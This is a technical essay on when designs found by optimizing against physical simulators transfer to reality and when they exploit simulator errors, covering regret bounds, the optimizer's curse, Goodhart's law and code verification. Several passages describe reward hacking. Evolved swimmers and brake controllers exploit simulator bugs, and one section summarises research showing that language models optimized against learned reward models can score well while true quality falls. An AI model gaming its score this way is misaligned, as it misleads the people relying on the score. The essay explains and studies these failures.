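# Why some physical simulators yield optimized designs that transfer to reality while others invite exploits

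## What it means for an optimized design to transfer or to exploit its simulator

Engineers often leave part of a design to two programs. An optimizer proposes shapes or control rules, a simulator predicts how well each proposal would work, and the optimizer keeps revising its proposal until the predicted performance stops improving. Engineers design aircraft parts, optical chips and robot controllers this way, mainly because a simulated trial costs much less than a physical one. But no simulator is exact, so the search can end at a design that scores well only because the simulator overestimates its performance.

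How much this matters varies greatly from field to field. In *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer*, Piggott, Lu and colleagues (2015) used an optimizer to design a silicon component 2.8 micrometres across that sorts two wavelengths of infrared light into separate channels. The devices they built worked, though somewhat less well than in simulation. By contrast, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that some of the simulated swimmers Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator's arithmetic errors added energy when those parts moved fast.

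### Designs, scores and errors

Most simulators start from equations of physics. A computer can rarely solve these exactly for a complicated shape, so the simulator divides space into small cells, or time into short steps, and solves an approximate version of the equations.

The design space is the set of all designs the optimizer may choose. *Engineering Design Optimization*, a textbook by Martins and Ning, represents a design as a list of numbers, called design variables. A plain rectangular wing can be described by two, its span and its chord (the distance from front edge to back). *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (Schul, Mason and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger design space, for a block of material 2 micrometres on a side, divided into 20-nanometre pixels that are each either filled or empty. The block has 100 × 100 × 100 pixels, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible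 designs.

The limits on the design variables matter as well as the number of variables. Martins and Ning describe an engineer who asks for the lightest structure but forgets to set a minimum thickness. The optimizer then makes thicknesses negative, which gives a negative weight.

The score is the number the optimizer tries to raise. Structural engineers usually speak of an objective, researchers who evolve designs speak of fitness, and robot trainers speak of reward, but the role is the same. Write P(x) for the score the simulator predicts for a design x, and R(x) for the score the real thing would get. The model error is the difference, e(x) = P(x) − R(x), so that

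P(x) = R(x) + e(x).

The optimizer has access only to P, so it cannot distinguish a design that ranks first because it is good from one that ranks first because its error is large and positive. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts a score of 10 for design A but predicts 11 for design B, which would really score 2. The optimizer returns B, even if the simulator is right about every other design.

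A design transfers when it performs in reality about as well as the simulator predicted. It is an exploit when its high score comes from an error in the simulator and disappears in reality. Designs can also fall between the two. The light splitter lost some performance when it was made in silicon, but it came much closer to transferring than to being an exploit. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, measure something similar called the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a robot controller's expected score in simulation and in the world. The sign of the difference also matters in optimization. If the simulator scores a good design too low, the optimizer passes it over and the engineer never learns about it, so the designs that get built are the ones scored too high.

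### How far an optimizer searches

An error does harm only if the search reaches it, and the common kinds of optimizer differ in where they go.

Gradient methods start from one design and compute how the score would change if each variable moved slightly. They then move all the variables a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeat until they reach a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. Schul and colleagues explain that in photonics, the adjoint method computes the whole gradient from two simulations per step, however many pixels there are, and that a typical run takes several hundred steps.

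Evolutionary methods keep a population of designs, alter them at random, and breed from the ones with the best scores. They need no gradient, and they can jump between designs that no path of steady improvement connects. They do not reliably find the best design, though people often call them global search because of these jumps. *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization* (Sigmund, 2011) re-examined a published beam design in which an evolutionary method decided which cells of a small grid should hold material. With 144 free cells, the method ran 15,730 simulations and reached a compliance of 64.25 (compliance measures how far the beam gives under its load, so lower is better). Sigmund's gradient method reached 64.18 with 60 simulations. When the beam no longer had to be symmetric, the evolutionary method had 288 free cells and did worse, reaching 65.79 after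 19,800 simulations, although every symmetric beam was still available to it. Even the smaller problem has about 10^42 possible layouts, so any method can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

Evolution searches a wide range of designs sparsely, while a gradient method searches one region efficiently. Gradient methods can still exploit simulator errors, because they follow an error that grows smoothly as the design changes just as they follow real performance. But they usually miss isolated faults, such as a calculation that breaks down past some threshold, because no slope leads to them. Random variation can produce a design that triggers such a fault by luck, and selection then keeps that design.

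Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks a robot's next action from its sensor readings. The policy acts in the simulator and is adjusted to collect more reward. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, which allows a great deal of trial and error. Each action also helps determine the situation the simulator must predict next, so over a long trial a policy can steer into situations that no engineer thought to check. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may do very well in simulation simply by exploiting inaccuracies and corner cases, and that such a policy can be dangerous to the robot and to people near it.

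### Linear physics against contact and time-stepping

Differences in the physics may explain the contrast between the splitter and the swimmers. A simulator should contain few errors for an optimizer to find when the governing equations are linear and experiments have confirmed them closely, but many when performance depends on contact, friction and stepping forward through time.

There are good reasons to expect this. Light in a silicon chip obeys Maxwell's equations, which are among the best-tested laws in physics, and engineers can measure the few material constants the equations need. For a single wavelength, the simulator solves one large system of linear equations for a steady pattern of light, so there are no time steps over which errors could build up.

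A walking robot is harder to simulate because its motion depends on contact with the ground. Real materials deform where they touch, friction varies with sliding speed, and a foot may stick, slip or lift off at any moment. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators replace this behavior with contact at single points, simplified friction laws, or springs and dampers, which can produce internal forces that have no physical counterpart. Simulators must also advance the motion in discrete steps, and shorter steps take more computing time. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms, finds that many simulation pipelines use simplified contact and coarse time steps to reduce computation, and so produce motion that looks plausible but does not match a real robot's.

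The two opening examples support the thesis less than they appear to, because they differ in more than their physics. Piggott and colleagues used gradient methods and Sims used evolution, so the type of search could explain some of the contrast. Selection also weakens the comparison. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and kept the best of more than 90 submissions, so their collection shows that exploits happen but not how often. Published optical devices were probably selected for success, since failed devices are harder to publish.

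The thesis, if it holds at all, will need qualifying, because there are also exceptions in both directions. Simple programs for designing stiff structures, which rest on linear elasticity, tend to fill a part with a checkerboard of solid and empty cells whose great stiffness is an artefact of the calculation. Four-legged robots trained entirely in contact simulators now walk over rough ground.

### Four places where a false gain can arise

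A false gain is a rise in the score that brings the designer nothing of value. It can come from the numerical solution, the physics, a difference between what was simulated and what someone builds or operates, or the score itself. "The simulator was wrong" can describe any of these failures, but they call for different remedies. Lehman and colleagues give an example of each failure.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brake is an example of failure in the numerical solution rather than in the underlying theory. In 1997 Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a very gentle landing.

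If a simulator's physics is missing or wrong, the computer may solve the equations perfectly and still get the wrong answer. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted well. The search put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model to forbid this, the search found an arrangement that violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The vetting did not prevent these exploits, presumably because it covered arrangements that chemists had reason to care about and the search was not limited to those.

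A false gain can also arise when the thing tested differs from the thing in use. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, testing every candidate on a real reconfigurable chip rather than in a simulator. After 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did the job perfectly on that chip at the laboratory's temperature, but it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one device. Even a physical test is therefore only a stand-in if the product will be used under other conditions. In simulation, the problem usually arises because the simulated design has sharp corners and exact dimensions that the factory can only approximate.

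Finally, the score may omit something the designer wants. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that met every formal specification and beat the best known solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The simulated optics may still have been correct. If so, the system would focus light as predicted if built, and the design would transfer in the strict sense but be useless. This kind of false gain needs separate treatment because a more accurate simulator would not remove it.

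In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) splits the reality gap, the mismatch between simulated and real environments, into gaps of dynamics, observation, distribution and objective. The objective gap, where the simulator counts episodes as successes even though they fail in reality, is a fault in the score. The distribution gap, where training leaves out situations the robot will meet, is a difference between the simulated setup and the one in actual use. Observation is a separate category because robots act on sensor data, which a simulator must also imitate. Numerical error is not a separate category, but there is a practical case for making it one. An engineer can often detect it without an experiment by rerunning the same design on a finer grid or with shorter time steps to see whether the score holds.

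### What "linear" does and does not cover

The word "linear" in the thesis describes how a fixed design responds to what acts on it, not how performance depends on the design. A shelf responds linearly to load, bending twice as far under twice the weight of books, but a shelf twice as thick bends only an eighth as far under the same weight.

The same holds for light. *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design* (2016) writes Maxwell's equations on a grid as

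A(z) x = b,

where b describes the light source, x lists the electric field in every cell, and z lists the permittivity of every cell, a property of the material that governs how it responds to the field. Hold the material fixed and the equation is linear in the field: double the source and the field doubles. Hold the field fixed and the equation is linear in the material. But the optimizer changes the material and the field changes in response, and the field that results, x = A(z)⁻¹b, is not a linear function of z at all.

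A toy version with a single cell shows the problem. The matrix has the form A(z) = D − ω²z, where ω is the frequency of the light and D comes from the geometry of the grid. Let D and b both equal 1. If ω²z is 0.5, the field is 1/0.5 = 2, and a one per cent fabrication error in the permittivity changes the field by about one per cent. If ω²z is 0.99, the field is 1/0.01 = 100, and a permittivity one per cent too low cuts it to about 50. Optical power is proportional to the square of the field, so it falls by three quarters. An optimizer that maximizes the field will move towards the second design, which is close to resonance. Absorption and leakage limit the peak in a real device, but the pattern is general, and the search moves towards designs that are most sensitive to small discrepancies.

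Chao, Amaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds as blueprints*, ran into both difficulties in a full-size problem. Using only linear materials, they looked for structures that draw as much power as possible from a tiny light source nearby. The design space still contained so many local optima that a better starting point led to simulated structures nearly ten times as good as those from the usual starting points. Many of the optima lay on what they call "knife-edge" ridges, where a slight change in the structure shifts it off resonance. The simulation can then be almost exactly right for the design as drawn, yet the fabricated device can perform much worse. Schul and colleagues report the same sensitivity to small fabrication variations in optimized photonic devices more generally, and it is a large part of why commercial chip factories were slow to adopt them.

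## Why the largest error matters more than the average error

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the loss from a simulator's errors. From here on, f(x) stands for the true score R(x) and g(x) for the simulated score P(x), so the model error is e(x) = g(x) − f(x). The design with the highest true score is "best", and the design with the highest simulated score, which the optimizer returns, is "chosen". The regret, the real performance lost by trusting the simulator, is f(best) − f(chosen).

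The simulator must have scored the chosen design at least as high as the best one:

g(chosen) ≥ g(best).

Each simulated score is a true score plus an error, so

f(chosen) + e(chosen) ≥ f(best) + e(best),

and rearranging gives

regret = f(best) − f(chosen) ≤ e(chosen) − e(best).

If the error never exceeds ε in either direction on any design, the right-hand side is at most ε − (−ε), so the regret is at most 2ε. For a simulator that is accurate to within one point on every design, the regret is therefore at most two points. It reaches two only if the simulator underrates the best design by one point and overrates the chosen design by one point. For instance, the regret is just under two points if the simulator gives 9 to a design worth 10 and slightly more than 9 to a design worth slightly more than 8. If the search stops δ short of the simulator's highest score, the limit becomes 2ε + δ.

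The bound e(chosen) − e(best) is tighter than 2ε because it depends only on the difference between two designs' errors. A constant bias therefore doesn't change which design is chosen. If a simulator reports every wing's lift-to-drag ratio three points too high, its fuel figures will be wrong, but the best wing will still score highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about scores for AI outputs: adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so selecting harder on the shifted score does no systematic harm.

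Overrating and underrating designs also have different effects. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a regret bound for any stand-in score, with one term for each kind of error. The underrating term is small as long as the simulator scores at least one good design about right. The overrating term is the largest overestimate anywhere in the design space, so a single badly overrated design makes it large.

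### A small average error guarantees nothing

The 2ε bound requires a limit on the uniform error, and engineers rarely have one. They usually have an average error, measured by comparing the simulator with reality on a sample of test designs.

Suppose a million designs have true scores between 0 and 1, and the simulator scores all of them exactly except 100, which it overrates by 5. The mean error is only 100 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005. An engineer who tests 1,000 designs at random will miss every faulty one with probability (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90 per cent, and would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the optimizer picks a faulty design every time, because each of them has a simulated score of at least 5 and no correctly scored design gets above 1.

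The predicted score is then wrong by 5, but the regret could be anything from 0 to 1. The simulator adds the same 5 to all 100 faulty designs, so the optimizer picks the one with the highest true score. If true scores were spread evenly and the faults were random, that design's true score would be about 0.99, and the engineer would lose almost nothing except an accurate prediction. Real cases are likely to be worse. Faults vary in size, so the search favours the most overrated design over the best of the faulty ones. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks also have an enormous number of bad options and only a few good ones, so an option that wins by being overrated will probably be bad.

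Testing the simulator's top-ranked designs would have exposed the fault on the first try. *Whether or Where?* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. It checks how well score and true quality agree among the top-scoring candidates, which requires knowing the true quality of some of them.

An average error can still be useful when there are few designs, because with N designs and a mean absolute error of δ, no single error can exceed Nδ. For ten designs with a mean error of 0.01, that limit is 0.1, which is reasonably tight. For the million designs in the example above, the limit is 500, which is too loose to be useful.

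The faulty designs can be ordinary and confined to one small region. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.99, then falls to 0 at dose 1. An analyst with unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over the doses fits a straight line through the origin, which has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of about 0.003. Because the line keeps rising, the optimizer chooses dose 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is zero. Moving the peak closer to dose 1 can make the mean squared error arbitrarily small without improving the decision. Fitting a second model to fresh data does not help, because it produces the same line.

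Bastani and colleagues also surveyed ten years of papers in the journal *Management Science* and found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported the gain. Of these, 53 measured the gain with the same model or one of the same family, and 25 of the 53 defended this by citing the model's predictive accuracy. To test how large a false gain this could produce, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could improve employment over random assignment. The usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. An engineer who quotes an optimized design's score from the simulator used to select it likewise risks reporting a gain that doesn't exist.

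Optimization changes which errors matter because it changes which designs the simulator evaluates. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from one run. A language-model agent used a fast learned model to search for wings with a high lift-to-drag ratio, then checked its proposals in a slow flow simulation. The learned model predicted a ratio of 32.76 for the first wing, and the flow simulation gave 32.06. For the second wing, the figures were 35.70 and 33.15. The second wing was better, but the flow simulation confirmed only about a third of the predicted improvement, and the learned model's error more than tripled in one step.

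### Choosing the winner among noisy scores

Random error alone can make the winning score too high, without any fault in the simulator. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, an option is more likely to win if its error is positive, so the winner's true value is on average lower than its estimate. With three equally good options and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

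The effect grows with the number of options, though slowly. The chance that a normal error exceeds t times its spread σ falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among n designs, the expected number with errors that large is therefore about n·e^(−t²/2), which drops to one when t = √(2 ln n). So the winner's score is too high by roughly

σ√(2 ln n).

This approximation is somewhat high, giving 3.7σ for a thousand designs and 5.3σ for a million, when the exact averages are about 3.2σ and 4.9σ. Going from a thousand designs to a million adds less than 2σ.

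Nobody loses anything in this example, because all the designs are equally good. The engineer is disappointed but has no regret. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of statistical corrections for randomized experiments, treats the bias in the winner's estimate and the regret as separate problems, and warns that one correction will not be best for both. Figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, show how the two come apart. They gave three options different true values and varied the gap between neighbours. With a gap equal to the spread of the errors, the expected disappointment was 0.54 and the decision maker chose correctly 73 per cent of the time. With a gap three times as large, disappointment fell to 0.07 and the choice was right 98 per cent of the time. (The original paper had put the disappointment at the smaller gap at only 0.22.)

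Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The engineer starts from a prior, a belief about how good designs of this kind usually are, and pulls every score towards it. If true scores have mean m and spread s, and the errors have spread σ, the corrected score is

m + [s² / (s² + σ²)] × (g − m).

When σ is the same for every design, the correction lowers the winner's predicted score but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose designs of some type average 5 with a spread of 2. Design A scores 8 in a regime where the simulator's errors have a spread of 1, and design B scores 9 where they have a spread of 3. The corrected scores are 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B, so the engineer should build A.

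The fraction in brackets is also the share of the winner's lead that is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) identifies it with heritability in the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. If true scores vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is one half. Among a thousand such designs, the winner's simulated score is on average 4.6σ above the mean, and its true score is 2.3σ above. The design with the highest true score is on average 3.2σ above the mean. The winner's simulated lead is therefore twice its true lead, but the engineer still gets about 70 per cent of the available improvement.

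The correction is only as accurate as its prior and its estimate of σ. Mudd (2025) proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment on large online testing platforms, partly to make the result less sensitive to the prior. Estimating σ is harder for simulators because most of their errors are systematic. Rerunning a design gives the same wrong score, so the engineer has to compare simulated scores with real measurements. But even a crude prior can catch a large error. Anyone who knew that true scores cannot exceed 1 would immediately reject the winner among the million designs, and Feldt reasoned the same way, informally, when he became suspicious of his near-perfect aircraft brakes.

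### Light and heavy tails

The winner's error grows slowly when the errors are normal. If the chance of an error above tσ instead falls as 1/t³, the largest of n errors is roughly n^(1/3) × σ, which is 10σ for a thousand designs and 100σ for a million. Such distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a value beyond t falls more slowly than any exponential.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the distribution of errors affects true scores under extreme selection. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper is about language models trained to score well on a learned reward model, but two of its theorems apply to any score that is a true value plus an independent error. Both concern the average true score of designs whose simulated score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold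 rises without limit. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true scores have no upper limit, this average also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true scores have much lighter tails, the average falls back to that of a design picked at random. In the heavy-tailed case, an extreme score is much more likely to come from one enormous error than from real quality, so it carries almost no information about quality.

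Keeping the search close to familiar behaviour does not necessarily prevent this. Developers of language models commonly add a training penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original's. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. If the model produces outputs with an error of at least t with probability only c/t, its average reward rises by about c, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows.

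Whether a simulator's errors have a heavy tail probably depends on its physics. A passive optical device cannot transmit more light than it receives, and a solver that respects this will not report a transmission far above 100 per cent, so the error in that score is limited. There is no such limit when time-stepping adds energy to a simulated body. If each step multiplies the error from the previous one, as can also happen in learned world models, very large errors may be common enough to produce a heavy tail.

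Light tails are not enough, however. When Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models, the distributions looked mostly light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing such models too hard lowers true quality. They suspect that the errors depend on the true score, whereas their reassuring theorem applies only when the two are independent. They give an example of the damage dependence can do. True scores are normal with average 0 and spread 1. The simulator is exact for very good and very bad designs, and has unbiased normal errors of spread 2 for designs within 1 of the average. Almost every extremely high simulated score then belongs to a middling design with a large error. As the threshold for selecting designs rises, the average true score of those that pass approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because designs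 at the upper edge of the middling range need the smallest error to pass. With either limit, the average true score stops improving, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased for designs of every quality.

Others have since extended the analysis. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a parallel result about tails, and distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. Let true scores have variance a, errors variance b, and let c be the covariance between them, all jointly normal with mean zero. Among designs with a simulated score above a high threshold m, the average true score is then about

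[(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)] × m.

When c = 0, the formula gives the Bayesian fraction again. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the formula for true scores that vary more than the errors, a case they call benign. The fraction is then always positive, so stricter selection keeps yielding better designs, even though simulated and true scores become almost uncorrelated among the top designs.

The guarantee can fail if the errors vary more than the true scores and the simulator mainly overrates bad designs. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and selecting harder on the simulated score makes the result steadily worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low true scores and optimization drives the true score to its minimum. The decline in their example is faster when the error has a lighter tail, contrary to what the earlier results might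 suggest. So the engineer needs to know which designs the simulator overrates as well as how large its errors get.

### What keeps the loss small in practice

The simulator makes nearly the same error on two photonic blocks that differ in a single pixel, so the errors of different designs are not independent. If they were, optimization in large design spaces would be hopeless. The block described earlier has 2^1,000,000 possible designs, for which the formula σ√(2 ln n) gives an absurd result, a winner overrated by about 1,177σ.

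Smooth errors do much less harm than their size suggests. Let the true score be f(x) = 1 − x², with x between −1 and 1, and let the error be e(x) = 0.1x. The error is never larger than 0.1, so the 2ε bound allows a regret of 0.2. But the simulated score 1 − x² + 0.1x peaks at x = 0.05, where the true score is 0.9975, so the regret is only 0.0025, one-eightieth of the bound. Near a rounded peak, regret grows with the square of the error's slope, so an error that changes slowly from one design to the next moves the chosen design slightly and causes little regret. This doesn't hold for an overflow or a missed collision, because the error jumps.

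The number of design variables determines how many different errors the optimizer can choose among. Suppose the error stays about the same until some variable moves by a tenth of its range. Two variables then give roughly 100 separate errors, and if the errors are normally distributed, the largest overestimate is about 2.5 standard deviations. With ten variables, there are roughly 10^10 separate errors, and the largest overestimate is a little over 6 standard deviations. Bastani and colleagues make the same argument for fitted models, where more input dimensions leave more room for regions where the model's predictions are too high.

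The 2ε bound also holds for a search that visits only some of the designs, if ε is the largest error among those visited and regret is measured against the best of them. An engineer who starts from a proven wing and lets a gradient method make modest changes therefore needs the simulator to be accurate only near that wing, but will not find better designs far away. Drawing a limited number of random samples also gives some protection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Its bound on the reward grows only as a power of log n, even for some heavy-tailed scores, so this kind of selection avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

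More search does no harm if the design the simulator scores highest is also the best design in reality. In one such case, a gene-circuit design problem, Flynn (2026) found in *Fidelity Regret* that more search reduced regret.

Engineers can also build caution into the score. Suppose they have an estimate u(x) that is at least as large as the error's magnitude for each design, and they maximize g(x) − u(x) instead of g(x). This pessimistic score never exceeds the true score, and for the best design it falls short by at most 2u(best), so the regret is at most 2u(best) however much the simulator overrates other designs. Buckman and colleagues prove a result of this kind for policies learned from recorded data, and show that penalizing departures from the recorded behaviour is a cruder version of the same method. Too much pessimism leads engineers to reject good designs whose scores are merely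 uncertain. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore adjusts the degree of pessimism to the estimated shape of the top end of the score distribution. The guarantee holds only if u(x) bounds the error even for designs unlike any that the engineers have tested.

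## How engineers measure a simulator's error

The bounds in the previous section are useful only if an engineer knows how large the simulator's errors are. Code verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Solution verification estimates the error that a finite grid causes in a particular result. Validation compares results with experiments to see whether the equations describe reality well enough. Engineers try to do these three checks in that order, because a coding mistake can cancel a mistake in the physics and make a bad simulator agree with an experiment.

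### Testing the code on a made-up answer

Engineers can test a code by comparing its output with an exact solution, but realistic problems rarely have one. In the method of manufactured solutions, the engineer picks a solution first and then works out which problem it solves.

In a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperature zero, the temperature T obeys −T″ = q in suitable units, where q is the heat supplied at each point x. The engineer picks T = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends, and differentiates it twice to get q = π² sin(πx). Given this q, the code should return the sine curve. The chosen answer need not be physically realistic. *IMEX Schemes for Compressible Flow using Hybridizable Discontinuous Galerkin Methods* (2026) tests a gas-flow code on travelling sine waves, adding artificial source terms so that the waves satisfy the equations.

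The engineer then repeats the run on finer grids. With ten cells, a standard scheme overestimates the temperature at the middle of the rod by 0.0083, and with twenty cells by 0.0021. Halving the cell size h divides the error by four, so the error is proportional to h². The exponent is called the order of accuracy, and the code passes if the observed order matches the order theory predicts for the scheme.

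If a typing mistake makes the code apply only 99 per cent of the heat, the middle of the rod is too cold by 0.0018 with ten cells, 0.0080 with twenty and 0.0095 with forty. On the coarsest grid, the faulty code is more accurate than the correct one because its two errors partly cancel. The mistake becomes apparent only when the grid is refined, so engineers test the order of the error, meaning how fast it shrinks as the cells get smaller, as well as its size.

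*Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) reports such tests for a program that designs cooling structures. The observed order was 2.00 for heat conduction and 0.81 for heat carried by a flow, where the scheme should give about 1. The choice of grid can make a code look more accurate than it is. *A Jacobian-free Newton-Krylov method for high-order cell-centred finite volume solid mechanics* (2026) reports slightly better orders than theory predicts on regular grids, and attributes them to errors that cancel between neighbouring cells.

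Manufactured solutions are usually smooth, like a sine curve, but optimized structures often have sharp corners and abrupt changes of material. A code can therefore show second-order convergence on test problems that are much easier than those it must solve during optimization.

### Checking the gradient

A gradient method also depends on the code that computes the gradient. The simplest check is to change one design variable slightly, rerun the simulation and compare the change in score with the change predicted from the gradient. A Taylor test repeats this with smaller and smaller steps. Halving the step divides the mismatch by about four if the gradient is right (order 2), but only by about two if it is wrong (order 1).

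The cooling program had orders of 2.00 for pure conduction, 2.08 for one flow model and 1.26 for another. *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* counts all three as confirmation, but 1.26 is closer to the order expected from a wrong gradient than from a correct one. Rounding errors or an incompletely converged solution could also lower the order, so this result needs further checking.

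In *A Discrete Adjoint Gas-Kinetic Scheme for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared an adjoint derivative with one from a separate program that follows the effect of a change forwards through the calculation. The results were −0.0011895298 and −0.0011895300, a difference of about two parts in ten million. But both programs came from the same flow code, so they would share any mistake in it. The derivative was also taken with respect to the temperature of the incoming gas, so the comparison did not directly test the shape gradients used in the later optimizations. A more convincing, though indirect, test of those gradients started from a distorted turbine blade. The optimizer recovered the original profile and removed 99.9 per cent of the mismatch in ten steps.

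Gradient errors often occur at boundaries. In a second paper from the group, *An Implicit Discrete Adjoint Gas-Kinetic Scheme for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that the adjoint code must differentiate every step of the wall calculation consistently, or the gradient may contain significant errors. A wrong gradient usually leads the search to a poor design or stops it early. It can't produce an exploit by itself, because the simulator computes the score separately.

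### Estimating the grid error in one result

A correct code still gives an inexact answer on a finite grid. Richardson extrapolation estimates the error by assuming that, on fine enough grids, the result f behaves like

f(h) = f₀ + C·h^p,

where f₀ is the answer on an infinitely fine grid. The formula has three unknowns (f₀, C and p), so three simulations determine them.

Suppose a quantity comes out as 1.060 on a coarse grid, 1.015 on a grid with cells half the size and 1.00375 after halving again. The successive changes are 0.045 and 0.01125, and the first is four times the second, so

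p = ln(0.045 / 0.01125) / ln 2 = 2.

The remaining error on the finest grid is the last change divided by 2^p − 1, or 0.01125 / 3 = 0.00375. Subtracting it from the finest grid's result gives an extrapolated value of 1.000.

The extrapolated value is itself an estimate, so engineers usually report an error band as well. Patrick Roache proposed a standard one, the grid convergence index, in a paper titled *Perspective*. With f₁ the result on the finest grid, f₂ the result on the next and r the ratio of their cell sizes, the index is

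GCI = F × |f₂ − f₁| / |f₁| / (r^p − 1).

F is a safety factor. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, recommends 1.25 for three or more grids and 3.0 for two, because engineers can't calculate the order from only two. In the example, the index is 1.25 × 0.01125 / 1.00375 / 3, or about 0.47 per cent. In the tutorial's own example, the pressure recovery of a supersonic engine inlet, the index was 0.10 per cent. The observed order was 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2, perhaps because of shock waves, uneven grids or the turbulence model.

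All this holds only once the grids are fine enough for the formula to apply, as Phillips and Roy (2014) stress. That can take a very fine grid. Lockard, of NASA, cites a 1998 observation that the error in steady flow simulations often has to fall to levels as small as 0.1 per cent before the expected order appears.

The tutorial recommends testing for this by checking that the index for the two coarser grids is r^p times the index for the two finer ones. This test is weak if the engineer has fitted p to the same three results, because the ratio of the two sides then always equals f₁/f₂, which is close to one whenever the two finest results are close. If the finest result had been 1.010 instead of 1.00375, the fitted order would have been 3.17, which makes no sense for a second-order scheme. But the ratio would have been 0.995, closer to one than the 0.989 in the original example. Comparing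 the observed order with the theoretical one, or running a fourth grid, is a stronger test.

An optimizer may run hundreds of simulations, so engineers often use a coarser grid than they would for a final result. On the middle grid of the example, the error is 1.5 per cent. Grid error can change the ranking of designs only if it varies from one design to another, and a grid study of the starting design alone doesn't measure that variation.

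### Why some equations come with error bounds

For some equations, mathematicians can prove how fast the grid error must shrink. The equations must first be well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Linear elasticity meets these conditions when supports hold the structure in place. The equations for rigid bodies with dry friction can fail them. In 1895 Paul Painlevé described a sliding rod whose equations of motion have no solution in some positions and several in others. In such cases there is no single exact answer for shorter time steps to approach.

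For elasticity, the main result is Céa's lemma. The finite element method divides a structure into small elements and considers only displacements that the mesh can represent, such as those that vary linearly across each element. Let u be the true displacement, u_h the computed one and v any other displacement the mesh can represent. Write ‖·‖ for the energy norm, which measures a displacement by the elastic energy it stores. The method makes the error u − u_h perpendicular, in the sense of this norm, to everything the mesh can represent. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

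‖u − v‖² = ‖u − u_h‖² + ‖u_h − v‖².

The left-hand side is therefore never smaller than ‖u − u_h‖², so no displacement on that mesh is closer to the true displacement than the computed one. (For less symmetric equations, the same holds up to a constant factor, by Céa's lemma.) The grid error depends only on how well the mesh can represent the true displacement. With linear elements and a smooth solution, ‖u − u_h‖ shrinks in proportion to h.

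The same equation gives the direction of the error. Set v = 0, and ‖u‖² = ‖u_h‖² + ‖u − u_h‖². For a structure under a fixed load, ‖u‖² is its compliance, so

true compliance = computed compliance + ‖u − u_h‖².

The simulated structure can bend only in ways the mesh can represent, so it is always at least as stiff as it would be under the exact equations. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, state this result for heat conduction, which has the same mathematical form. They use the term "false minima" for designs whose computed compliance is low because the error is large.

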